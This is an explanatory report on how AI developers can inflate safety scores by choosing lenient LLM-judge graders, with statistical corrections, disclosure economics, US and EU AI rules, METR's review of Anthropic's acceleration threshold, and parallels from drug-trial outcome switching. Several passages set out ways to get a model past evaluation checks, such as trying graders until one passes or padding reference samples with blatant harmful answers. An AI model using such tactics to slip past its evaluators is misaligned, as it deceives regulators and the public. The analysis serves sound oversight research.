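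Statisticians call the inflation of a winning score the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on public AI leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, picked the top-scoring model on each sample, and compared its score there with its score on the full set. Every model faces the same tasks, so the method accounts for correlation between the models' scores. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that luck had added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, including 7 times by less than 0.9 points.

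Picking the best result can raise a score far more when one company makes many attempts. When Singh and colleagues simulated private testing on Chatbot Arena, trying 20 versions of a model raised the best score by about 50 points.

A longer test reduces this kind of luck. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it. Adding tasks helps much less against evaluator shopping, because the differences between graders come largely from how they read the same answers.

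### One lenient grader is enough

A developer that already knows which grader is lenient doesn't need luck. Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of acceptable answers that it clears. If the true rate is $\pi$, the grader will on average report

$$p = \pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp).$$

The first term counts the harmful answers that the grader catches, and the second counts the acceptable answers that it flags by mistake.

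Suppose the model with a 12% true rate gives 1,000 answers, of which 120 are harmful. A lenient grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99 catches 84 of them and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 880. The measured rate is 9.3%, so the model passes. A strict grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 catches 114 and wrongly flags 44. The measured rate is then 15.8%, so the model fails.

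The lenient grader misjudges 45 answers and the strict one misjudges 50, so the developer could truthfully say that it chose the more accurate grader. Harmful answers are so rare in this test that a grader can miss almost a third of them with little effect on its overall accuracy. A regulator who asks for an accuracy figure will therefore not learn what share of harmful answers the grader misses.

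Setting $p$ to 10% and solving for $\pi$ gives the highest true rate that each grader lets through. It is 13.0% under the lenient grader and 5.6% under the strict one.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

If the regulator knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. The method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges in two steps. Collecting the terms that contain $\pi$ gives

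$$p = (1-Sp) + \pi\,(Se+Sp-1),$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

The two graders' reports now agree, since $(0.0928+0.99-1)/0.69 = 0.12$ for the lenient grader and $(0.158+0.95-1)/0.90 = 0.12$ for the strict one. A developer would therefore gain nothing, on average, by choosing the lenient grader.

In practice, the sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from reference labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a sample graded by both people and the judge. They also calculate a margin of error that accounts for the limited size of both the sample and the test. In their simulations with 200 reference labels and 1,000 test answers, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did.

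The margins are wide, though. If half of the 200 reference labels in the invented case were harmful and half acceptable, the formula that Lee and colleagues use would give the corrected rate a margin of about 4 points either way for the lenient grader and 5 points for the strict one. The regulator could not tell a true rate of 12% from one of 10%. It could instead have people grade 200 randomly chosen answers from the model, which would give a margin of about 4.5 points.

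Lee and colleagues compared those two uses of human effort. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of seven LLM judges was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than using the human verdicts alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Judges will probably meet this standard more often as they improve, and the saving could be large, since in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) a reference label costs about 16 times as much as a judge's score.

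A correction can also fail when the labelled sample differs from the real test. One popular method, prediction-powered inference, takes the grader's rate on the test and adds the average gap between human and grader verdicts in the sample. In the half-harmful sample, people would find 50% of the answers harmful and the lenient grader 35.5%, a gap of 14.5 points. Adding that gap to the grader's 9.3% on the test gives nearly 24%, twice the true rate, because the sample contained far more harmful answers for the grader to miss.

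The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't have this problem, because it uses separate error rates for harmful and acceptable answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this by varying the share of positive cases in the sample from 30% to 70% while keeping the share in the test at about 51%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by less than 0.7 points on average, while the paper's own method was off by 14 points at either extreme.

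The Rogan–Gladen correction does require the grader to make errors at the same rates in the sample as in the test. Suppose the lenient grader caught 70% of an older model's harmful answers but catches only 50% of the new model's, because they are subtler. If the new model's true rate is 12%, the grader would report 6.9%. Correcting with the old sensitivity raises this only to 8.5%, so the model would still pass.

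Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind in real data. Two LLM judges graded answers to exam questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as $J = Se+Sp-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For one judge, Gemma 4 31B, $J$ was similar for the two models in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67), but in biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen.

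The correction also divides by $J$, so a poor judge magnifies any error. At a $J$ of 0.18, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes more than five points in the corrected rate. In biology, a comparison that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the worse model higher. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model, but this cancels much of the saving that made the correction attractive.

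A developer that supplies the reference sample has a new way to shop, because it could fill the sample with blatantly harmful answers that almost any grader catches. The measured sensitivity would then be too high and the corrected rate too low.

### What a sceptical regulator would infer

A regulator that can't correct a score can still be suspicious of it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed how an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. The party can withhold facts but can't falsify them, and the decision-maker knows the party's motives. Milgrom proved that in this case the decision-maker will assume the worst about anything withheld, so the party will disclose everything relevant.

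Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose four developers have harmful-response rates of 2%, 6%, 10% and 14%, and a regulator treats any silent developer as average, at 8%. The developers at 2% and 6% do better by disclosing their rates. The remaining silent developers are at 10% and 14%, so the regulator now treats each as 12%, and the developer at 10% discloses too. Only the developer at 14% is still silent, and the regulator can infer its rate.

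Milgrom also considered a decision-maker who has time to look at only some of the facts. The party presenting them shows the most favourable ones, and the decision-maker assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A regulator could treat a single score the same way. In the invented case, a regulator that knew the developer had tried three graders would know that the lowest rate is on average 3.4 points below the true rate. It could then read a reported 8.6% as 12%, so the developer would gain nothing by shopping for a grader.

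This reasoning depends on the regulator knowing how many scores exist. Milgrom acknowledges that his model lets the decision-maker verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves aside the case where it can't. Later economists studied that case, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises their finding that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the party can't prove that it has no more. For example, a developer that tried only one grader can't easily prove that it didn't try four others and delete the results. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) adds that unravelling is also incomplete when disclosure is costly.

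Whether the regulator can work out the number of attempts from the developer's incentives depends on how the developer decides when to stop. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) studies a firm whose research effort nobody else can observe. The firm commits to an amount of research at the start, so a regulator that understands its incentives can deduce the amount and be suspicious if any results are missing. In equilibrium the firm discloses everything, and it has to do more research than it would if others could see its effort.

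A developer choosing among graders is more likely to try one, look at the score and then decide whether to try another. Felgenhauer and Xu (2021), in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, point out that the regulator then generally can't work out the number of attempts, even if it knows the developer's plan. In the invented case, a developer that stops at the first pass and gives up after five failures ends with a pass 84% of the time. Only 37% of those passes come from the first grader. The rest follow at least one failure, but the regulator sees a single passing score in every case.

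The regulator could subtract the average inflation from every score reported on its own. If half of all developers tried one grader and half reported the best of three, that average would be about 1.7 points. Subtracting it would correct too little for developers who shopped and penalise those who didn't, giving them a reason to start.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020) shows that making every test visible to the regulator can backfire. When tests are hidden, a regulator may approve a product that it would have rejected on the full evidence. But when tests are visible, a company that already expects approval may stop testing, because a mildly bad result could lead the regulator to reject a product the company still wants to sell. If its tests were hidden, the same company would keep testing and would withdraw the product if the results were bad enough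 to worry the company itself. Visibility backfires in this way only if the company cares somewhat about safety and the regulator is ready to approve on little evidence. Where a regulator requires a score before approval, a developer can't avoid testing, but it might skip a second grader that would have revealed a fault.

### When graders disagree more

Skreta and Veldkamp published a model of ratings shopping in 2009. They wanted to explain why an upward bias in credit ratings had appeared only recently, although the companies that issue assets had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s. In the model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer sees several forecasts and publishes the best. Agencies give similar forecasts for a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by asking for another. Their forecasts for a complex asset differ more, so the best one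 is well above the average. Ratings can therefore become inflated as assets become more complex, even if no agency becomes less honest. More competition between agencies inflates ratings further, because the issuer has more forecasts to choose from.

Changing the spread of the graders' errors in the invented case, and leaving everything else alone, has the same effect:

| Spread of grader errors | Chance of a pass with one grader | Chance of a pass with the best of five |
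|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2% | 11% |
| 2 points | 16% | 58% |
| 4 points | 31% | 84% |

With a 1-point spread, the developer would probably do better to fix the model, but with a 4-point spread, four more graders would raise its chance of passing by 53 percentage points. In the terms of Skreta and Veldkamp's model, a plain refusal is like a simple asset because most graders recognise one, while deception and conditional medical advice are closer to complex assets. The model suggests that shopping will become more rewarding if regulators extend their rules from refusals to subtler behaviour.

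### Whether a stricter threshold would help

A regulator might accept that developers will shop and lower the limit to compensate. In the invented case, a limit of about 7.2% would cut the chance of a pass with the best of three graders from 67% to 31%, which is what the regulator would have had with one grader and the original limit. The lower limit also affects developers that don't shop, such as one whose model has a true rate of 8% and should pass:

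| Model and developer | Chance of a pass, limit 10% | Chance of a pass, limit 7.2% |
|---|---|---|
| True rate 12%, best of three graders | 67% | 31% |
| True rate 12%, one grader | 31% | 12% |
| True rate 8%, best of three graders | 97% | 81% |
| True rate 8%, one grader | 69% | 42% |

The safer model would fail the stricter limit more than half the time if its developer used one grader. The developer could nearly double the model's chance of passing by shopping for graders, so the stricter limit would encourage the practice it was meant to offset. The developer of the unsafe model could also try nine graders instead of three, which would bring that model's chance of passing back to 67%.

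McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, tried to design a threshold for scientists who repeat an experiment until the result is statistically significant. Correcting for the number of attempts scientists make now would fail, because they would make more under a stricter threshold. McCloskey and Michaillat instead divide the accepted false positive rate by the number of attempts they expect under the new threshold. They estimate that number at about five, using evidence on how often studies are completed. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, this raises the required result from 1.65 to 2.31 standard errors.

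McCloskey and Michaillat's correction works because each attempt needs new data and scientists eventually run out of time. Applying another grader to stored answers is much quicker, so the divisor for AI evaluations would have to be larger. If the number of attempts were unlimited, it would be very hard to set a strict enough threshold. If each grader had only a 1% chance of passing an unsafe model, and their errors were independent, a developer that tried 100 graders would have a 63% chance of getting at least one pass. Correlated errors would lower that chance, and McCloskey and Michaillat find that their correction is stricter than necessary when attempts are positively correlated.

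A stricter limit works even less well when graders differ in leniency. To stop the lenient grader from passing any model with a true rate above 10%, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 7.9%. A developer that used the strict grader would then need a true rate of 3.2% or less to pass, so the change would mostly burden developers that had chosen strict graders.

Raising the standard of evidence can also encourage manipulation, according to a model by Felgenhauer and Xu. A researcher in the model can get a favourable result by running genuine experiments or by manufacturing one that carries no information. A higher standard makes genuine experiments less likely to succeed by chance, so the researcher may find them less attractive and turn to manipulation. It can have the opposite effect on a researcher who cares enough about the truth. Felgenhauer and Xu conclude that the standard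 should be no higher for methods that are easy to manipulate than for methods that aren't, the opposite of what a suspicious regulator would probably do.

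## Where AI rules leave the choice to the developer

A developer can shop for a grader only where a rule leaves the choice open, as most existing AI rules in the United States and the European Union do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the companies that train the largest models. The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as medical software, and general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice details the duties that apply to general-purpose models. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software, and federal purchasing guidance covers the political neutrality of the language models that agencies buy.

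| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Who picks the test | Who picks the grader | What the developer or user must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Its safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments, results and outside involvement |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Developer | Developer | Developer | The same, with the framework described "in detail" |
| EU AI Act, accuracy duty | Provider | Provider | Provider | Metrics, reasons for choosing them, and expected accuracy overall and by group |
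| EU Code of Practice | Provider | Provider | Provider, often with outside evaluators | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, including evaluation methods |
| Local Law 144 | Nobody | City rules fix the calculation | Employer picks the auditor | A public summary of the audit |
| Federal neutrality guidance | Nobody sets a number | Vendor or agency | Vendor or agency | Documentation that the agency requests |

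None of the six sets a numerical limit on a graded score. The numbers in the state laws measure other things, such as the computing power used in training, the company's revenue, and how many deaths make a risk catastrophic. The Chinese standard, by contrast, requires 90% of answers to be clean.

None of these six rules sets a legal limit that a developer could get under by choosing its grader. Singh and colleagues documented companies picking the best of many private entries, but on a commercial leaderboard. The results from Zhang and from Fogliato and colleagues come from experiments, not from company filings with regulators. Under current American and European rules, the risk lies mainly in the thresholds that developers set for themselves, some of which the law then requires them to follow.

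### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to publish and comply with a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

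California's legislature found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the duties it wrote standardise the topics of a report much more than the measurements in it. Two companies could both comply while using different tests, graders and limits to report on the same danger.

Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that gives harmful answers to more than 5% of chemical and biological requests. If the framework doesn't specify a grader, the company could keep its promise under one of Zhang's wordings and break it under another.

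Changing the 5% limit would be conspicuous, because SB 53 requires the company to publish any material modification of its framework within 30 days, with a justification. Changing the judge would trigger that duty only if it counted as a material modification, which seems doubtful when the framework never mentioned a judge. A developer that sets its own limit can choose a lenient one at the start and never need to shop for an evaluator. The temptation to shop comes later, when a new model scores worse than the company expected and the published limit has become awkward to change.

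The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, since a company that tried ten graders and reported only the lowest rate might well be misleading the public. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the company could argue that each of the ten graders was a reasonable choice. A company that redacts its published documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, but that duty does not cover a discarded score that never appeared in a document.

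The first version of New York's RAISE Act required an independent compliance audit every year and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Cooley. The amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions. The audit concerned compliance in general, but an auditor might have asked which graders a company had tried.

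The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It expressly makes it a violation for a company not to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act also creates an office that can make rules and, Cooley notes, may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps make companies name their graders, and would not need a new law to do so. California's statute grants no similar power.

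### What counts as accurate in the EU

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines what this leaves to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must choose which metrics to use, how to combine them, what data to test on, and what result is good enough. In most cases, the provider also assesses its own compliance, though some systems need an outside assessment.

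An example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from pictures of moles. One such app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that software that labeled every mole harmless could be about as accurate, even though it would miss every melanoma.

Developers can avoid that trap by measuring precision, the share of flagged moles that are cancerous, and recall, the share of cancers that the software flags. They often combine the two in an F-score:

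$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and a higher $\beta$ gives recall more weight. In an invented comparison, system A has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.70, while system B has 0.35 and 0.95. The provider of each requires a score of at least 0.60:

| System | $F_1$ | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: fewer false alarms | 0.65, pass | 0.68, pass |
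| B: fewer missed cancers | 0.51, fail | 0.71, pass |

The provider of system B has an obvious reason to choose $F_2$, since that metric turns a failure into a pass. The provider also has a good medical reason, because a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment. Someone reading the documentation would see the same justification whichever reason led to the choice.

The threshold depends on what the software is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a system replacing a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to. They think no single number would work across so many uses. They expect the accuracy standard that European standards bodies are drafting to deal mostly with procedure. Companies will also be free to show compliance in other ways.

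Melanoma software can be checked against correct answers, because experts have labelled the images. But when a chatbot writes free text, the provider must make a fifth choice, which is who or what grades the answers.

The Code of Practice applies to providers of models that the EU regards as posing systemic risk, for which the legal proxy is $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers that sign it define their own risk tiers and their own criteria for acceptable risk. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, describes a compliance team documenting its evaluation methods, adversarial testing conditions and risk assessment. This documentation is more than a summary, and it goes to an authority that can ask questions. But Christoph finds no agreed evaluation method behind it, and warns against reports with no common structure. His proposed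 template covers access, methods for drawing out a model's abilities, statistics and known limitations. Neither the template nor Barnett and Thiergart's list of assumptions specifically mentions the grader.

### Hiring software and federal contracts

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves less choice. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The city's rules specify how to calculate bias. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$, and the employer must publish it.

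That calculation doesn't require a judge to interpret anything, so employers have little scope to shop for a favorable grader. But the employer still chooses the auditor, and the figures depend on which applicants' data the auditor uses. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, subject to other laws against discrimination.

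The federal neutrality rules began in July 2025 with an executive order telling agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that tells agencies to write the principles into contracts and obtain documentation from vendors. Neither document sets a minimum neutrality score or names a test. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract, so a favourable score still has commercial value.

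A government buyer is better placed than most regulators because it can run tests itself. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute. A federal agency could hardly have accepted such terms, since purchasing memos from 2025 require agencies to ensure that contracts let them test important systems. An agency could use this power to apply its own grader to a vendor's model, but it may not have the staff to do so. Ho and colleagues treat resources and independence as the central problems of public evaluation.

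### Two companies measure political bias

Two developers have published the kind of test a vendor might offer as evidence of neutrality, and each used its own model as the judge.

Anthropic's November 2025 test gave each model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as a request to defend a Democratic health policy and a request to defend a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had treated the two requests alike. Across 1,350 pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

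The ranking shows no crude favouritism, since the judge put two competitors ahead of models from its own family. Anthropic also had other graders repeat part of the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the sample and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters agreed with each other on only 85%.

Those figures are good but less decisive than they look. If two graders each approve about 90% of pairs, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 92% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.56. Disagreement also matters more when a score is close to the pass mark. If a contract set the pass mark at 95%, Claude Opus 4.1 would pass and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail by one point, although the Claude and GPT-5 judges differed on 8% of cases. Llama 4 would fail under any judge that agreed with the Claude judge at least roughly as often as GPT-5 did.

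OpenAI's October 2025 test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from left-leaning to right-leaning. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias, including stating political opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any bias.

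OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was a clear improvement, while Anthropic's test ranked it fifth out of six. These results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own older models and the companies define bias differently. If an agency received only one of the documents, its impression of GPT-5 would depend on which one, and the federal guidance doesn't determine which it should get. Neither company had to meet a legal limit, and nothing about the tests suggests that either chose its judge to get a favorable result. Anthropic released its test publicly, so anyone who doubts the judge can run the test with a different one.

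### A threshold of two

In the autumn of 2026, an outside evaluator checked a developer's account of whether it had reached one of the developer's own thresholds. The threshold concerned the speed of research, not the content of a model's answers, so the evidence was benchmark trends and internal records. The developer still had the same freedom to choose how to measure.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that two conditions must hold. First, the company must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Second, AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

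In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers didn't learn how close that estimate was to two.

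METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version of the report and spent August to October examining other internal data. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

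METR's own measurements, as Brinsa reports them, show how much depended on the method:

| Measure | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's leading indicator, calculated from the August report | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team, October | About 2 times |

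METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so a company free to choose among them could report and defend a figure well below or well above two. The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow in places, which may make the later acceleration look larger. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their own work about 12 times faster on average. METR gave this little weight because a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for a training run.

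Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because either an observation or an expectation is enough. An expectation is harder for outsiders to check, however, because future models can't be measured yet.

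Anthropic recorded its doubts in the private report, gave METR more access than METR had expected, and announced within a week of the assessment that it had met the threshold, so it would be unfair to call this evaluator shopping. But the public learned that the August figure was so close to two only because the company had let METR look. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

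### Why let developers choose?

One serious argument for leaving these choices to developers is that evaluation methods can become outdated within months, while official standards take years. Christoph, who wants more standardisation, accepts that methods are advancing faster than the formal standards that would make results comparable. In October 2025, the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up their work on the AI Act, but the target was still late 2026. By the time a regulator has settled on a test, models may score almost perfectly on it or may have seen the questions in training. Ho and colleagues give both as reasons why benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a system performs in practice.

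Another argument for letting developers choose is that they know what their systems are for, which failures they have already seen, and what their internal measurements mean. METR's assessment is some evidence for this, because the evaluators relied on Anthropic's researchers to explain the data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the right metric depends on where a system will operate and whom its errors will hurt. In their view, "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across all the high-risk uses that the AI Act covers.

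Compulsory tests also impose costs on developers. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that EU law applies to any such burden. A measure must be suitable for its aim and no more restrictive than an equally effective alternative, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. A compulsory test that every model passes would probably fail the suitability condition, because the company would have to pay for a test that didn't help the regulator tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

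Critics reply that if developers have discretion and nobody inspects them, regulators must depend on luck. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to enforce its law through press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. New York may find even that difficult, because the amendments to the RAISE Act also removed its protections for employees who report safety concerns. Illinois lawmakers have responded by adding a yearly outside audit to their version of the law.

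The critics can also use the argument from knowledge against leaving the choice to developers. The developer's superior understanding of its system also makes it best able to tell which grader will overlook the system's faults. Outsiders know less partly because the developer controls what they see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues themselves note that auditors and enforcement agencies may lack the access and resources to assess a provider's choice of metric.

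The case for developer choice is much stronger for tests than for graders. A new model may need new questions, and its developer may be the right party to write them, but that doesn't mean the developer needs to choose the grader after seeing the scores or keep quiet about the other graders it tried. The objection about cost is also weaker for graders. Designing a new biological-weapons evaluation takes scarce experts, while running another grader over answers the company has already stored costs little. A better grader may appear within the year, which is a reason not to write one into a statute, but this has no bearing on whether a developer should have to say which grader it used.

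## What drug trials show about choosing the measure of success

Drug companies have paid for tests of their own products for far longer than AI developers have. Industry funds about 70% of clinical trials (Oostrom 2024, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*), and the company behind a trial usually helps choose the measure of success. Researchers have measured how much that choice matters, and journals and governments have tried to restrict it.

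### The primary outcome

A clinical trial normally measures many things. An antidepressant trial might record patients' scores on a depression scale after four and eight weeks, how many recovered, how many dropped out and how well they slept. Before the trial starts, the investigators should name one of these, or occasionally two, as the primary outcome. The trial succeeds or fails on that outcome, and the others are secondary.

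If the investigators choose the measure of success after seeing the data, they get several chances at a favorable result, as a developer does with several graders. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one outcome, it has about a 30% chance of doing so on at least one of 14 independent outcomes.

Researchers call it outcome switching when a sponsor promotes a secondary outcome to primary, leaves out a disappointing outcome, or reports results from week four instead of week eight. A sponsor can also keep the outcome and change the scale that measures it. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* mentions a change of scale during the trial as one possible reason so many results favoured new drugs for rheumatoid arthritis.

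Changing the scale is the closest equivalent to changing a grader. A sponsor that switches from one depression scale to another can still claim that the drug relieves depression. If it measures sleep instead of depression, its claim changes too, and an attentive reader may wonder why.

### Unpublished rating scales

No blood test measures the severity of schizophrenia, so psychiatrists use rating scales. An interviewer scores the patient on a list of items, such as delusions or social withdrawal, and adds up the points. A rating scale works much like an LLM judge's rubric. Some trial teams use a scale that other researchers have published and tested, and some write their own.

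Marshall, Lockwood and colleagues (2000), in *Unpublished rating scales*, investigated whether a trial's result is related to whether its rating scale had been published. They drew 300 trials at random from a register of about 4,000, half of drugs and half of other treatments. After exclusions, 149 trials remained, with 456 comparisons between a treated group and a control group. One rater, who did not know the result, checked whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the scale before the trial report appeared. Another rater, who did not know whether the scale had been published, decided whether the treatment had done better than the control.

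The raters used two definitions of winning. The loose one accepted any significant difference the trial's authors claimed, even on a single item of the scale. The strict one required a significant difference in the total score at the end of the trial.

| Comparisons that the treatment won | Unpublished scale | Published scale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials, loose definition | 74 of 133 (56%) | 131 of 323 (41%) | 1.37 |
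| All trials, strict definition | 40 of 133 (30%) | 50 of 323 (15%) | 1.94 |
| Drug trials, strict definition | 18 of 59 (31%) | 33 of 173 (19%) | 1.60 |
| Non-drug trials, strict definition | 22 of 74 (30%) | 17 of 150 (11%) | 2.62 |
| Trials with blind assessment, strict definition | 25 of 72 (35%) | 40 of 208 (19%) | 1.81 |

Under the strict definition, treatments were found to be effective almost twice as often on unpublished scales as on published ones. The gap persisted in trials where the scorers didn't know which patients had received the treatment, so the scorers' hopes for the treatment don't explain it. For non-drug treatments, Marshall and colleagues estimate that about a third of the successes under the strict definition would have disappeared if the teams had used published scales.

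They suspect that some teams dropped unfavourable items after seeing the data. Suppose treated patients do one point better than the control group on five items of a ten-item scale and one point worse on the other five. The totals are equal, but if the team drops two of the unfavourable items, the treatment wins by two points. If the scale were published, anyone familiar with it could notice the missing items. An unpublished scale usually belongs to the trial team or its colleagues, so nobody else is likely to object. Dropping items could also explain why the gap was larger in non-drug trials, which tended to use long scales, than in drug trials, where unpublished scales were often a single item.

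The association could have a more innocent explanation. Unpublished scales may be more common in small, poorly run trials, which could be enough to produce it. Or a team that teaches patients social skills might write a scale around those skills that could detect a real but narrow benefit. Marshall and colleagues see no good reason to believe that unpublished scales are better at detecting true effects, but their data can't rule this out. Their teams also agreed poorly at first on the strict definition (kappa 0.43), so the two most experienced raters redid that part and agreed perfectly.

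The study is 26 years old and covers one illness. But it is still the closest thing in medicine to a test of what happens when people choose their own graders, because it compares measures that outsiders could inspect with measures they couldn't.

### Whose drug wins

A sponsor's influence is easiest to see when two companies test the same pair of drugs against each other. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected such trials of newer antipsychotics. Two doctors read 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, with the drugs renamed "A" and "B" and the doses removed, and decided which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed on all 30, and in 27 the favoured drug was the sponsor's.

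Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to find out how this could happen, and much of what they found concerned doses. Some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that the best range was 4 to 8 mg and that higher doses had more side effects. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose.

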